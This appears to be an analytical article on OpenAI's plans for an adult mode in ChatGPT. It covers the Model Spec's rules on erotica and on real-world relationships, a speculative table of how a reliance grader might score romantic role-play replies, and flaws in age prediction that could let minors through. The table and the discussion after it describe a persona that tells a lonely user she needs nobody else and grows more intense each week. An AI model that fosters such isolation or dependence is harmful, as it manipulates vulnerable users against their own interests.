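According to Altman's September post, verified adults may already ask ChatGPT to flirt. Two rules in the Model Spec determine whether they may also ask it to act as a sexual partner. OpenAI can lift the limits on erotica for some users, but it cannot lift the higher-ranking rule on real-world ties. An adult mode could therefore let a persona have sex with the user in a story, but could not let it encourage the user to give up friends.

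OpenAI hasn't published its grader's instructions, so the last column of this table is an inference from the rules and from OpenAI's examples:

| Reply to an adult who asked for it | Sexual content rules | Likely result on the reliance test |
|---|---|---|
| Flirts with her | Allowed | Pass |
| Writes an explicit scene between two invented characters | Restricted now, allowed under the plan | Pass |
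| Plays her lover in an explicit scene | Restricted now, presumably allowed under the plan | Unclear |
| Tells her, as her lover, that she needs nobody else | No exception to the rule on real-world ties | Fail |

The third row is unclear because possessive language is common in erotic and romantic fiction. "You're mine" is a cliché in romance novels, but it is a warning sign when a chatbot says it to a lonely user. A grader that marks the phrase as a failure would fail a lot of harmless role-play. If OpenAI told the grader to ignore anything said in character, the test would miss a persona that was isolating someone.

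The rule against escalating closeness "proactively" creates a similar problem. A fictional lover who never makes the first move is a poor character, and a user who asked for a romance might reasonably complain. But if her first request counts as permission for everything that follows, the rule no longer protects her from a persona that becomes more intense every week.

OpenAI could most easily keep its promise to encourage real-world relationships when ChatGPT is out of character. A reminder to call a friend would spoil a love scene, and users would probably learn to ignore such reminders. ChatGPT could instead drop the role when a scene ends, or when the user mentions canceling plans, and ask about the user's life in its ordinary voice. The reliance test scores one reply at a time, so OpenAI would need another test to check whether ChatGPT drops the role when it should.

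Altman's condition that ChatGPT should act like a friend "only if you want it" doesn't resolve the conflict, because the people at greatest risk of emotional reliance are likely to be the ones who most want a devoted partner.

### Why the plan depends on age checks

ChatGPT refuses romantic role-play with teenagers, but a 15-year-old whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult would have access to it. According to the *Journal*, the age prediction system at one point classified 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats the figure. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, which would mean up to 12 million minors with access. The real number would be lower, because many teenagers give their true age when they register, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess it.

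The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% and takes it to mean that one in ten users could be misclassified, which is a different claim. If the rate applied to all users, most of the errors would block adults, who are the large majority of users, from erotica rather than give minors access to it. Some adults had already complained that ChatGPT treated them as teenagers.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's plan relied on predicting users' ages instead of strict identity checks. OpenAI could reduce the danger by requiring proof of age from everyone who wants erotica, as Altman's phrase "verified adults" implied it would. OpenAI told Fortune in October 2025 that adults whose age it couldn't confirm would have ways to prove it. Under that arrangement, adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers have to show a document or take a selfie, but OpenAI never asks for proof from teenagers who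 are mistaken for adults.

Checking every user's age would catch most of these teenagers. If the check wrongly passed 5% of minors (an invented figure) and its errors were unrelated to those of the prediction system, the number who got through would fall from 12 million to 600,000. But adults would have to give a selfie or identity document to Persona, the company that verifies ages for OpenAI, before they could read erotica. Some would refuse because they don't want their identity connected to their sexual interests, even though Persona deletes the images within a week.

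Common Sense Media's test of age prediction suggests that the problem persisted in 2026. The software moved none of the test's adult-registered accounts to the teen version after a week of messages with signs that the user was young. If adult mode had been available to every account the software had not flagged, a 13-year-old registered as an adult could have used it for at least a week.
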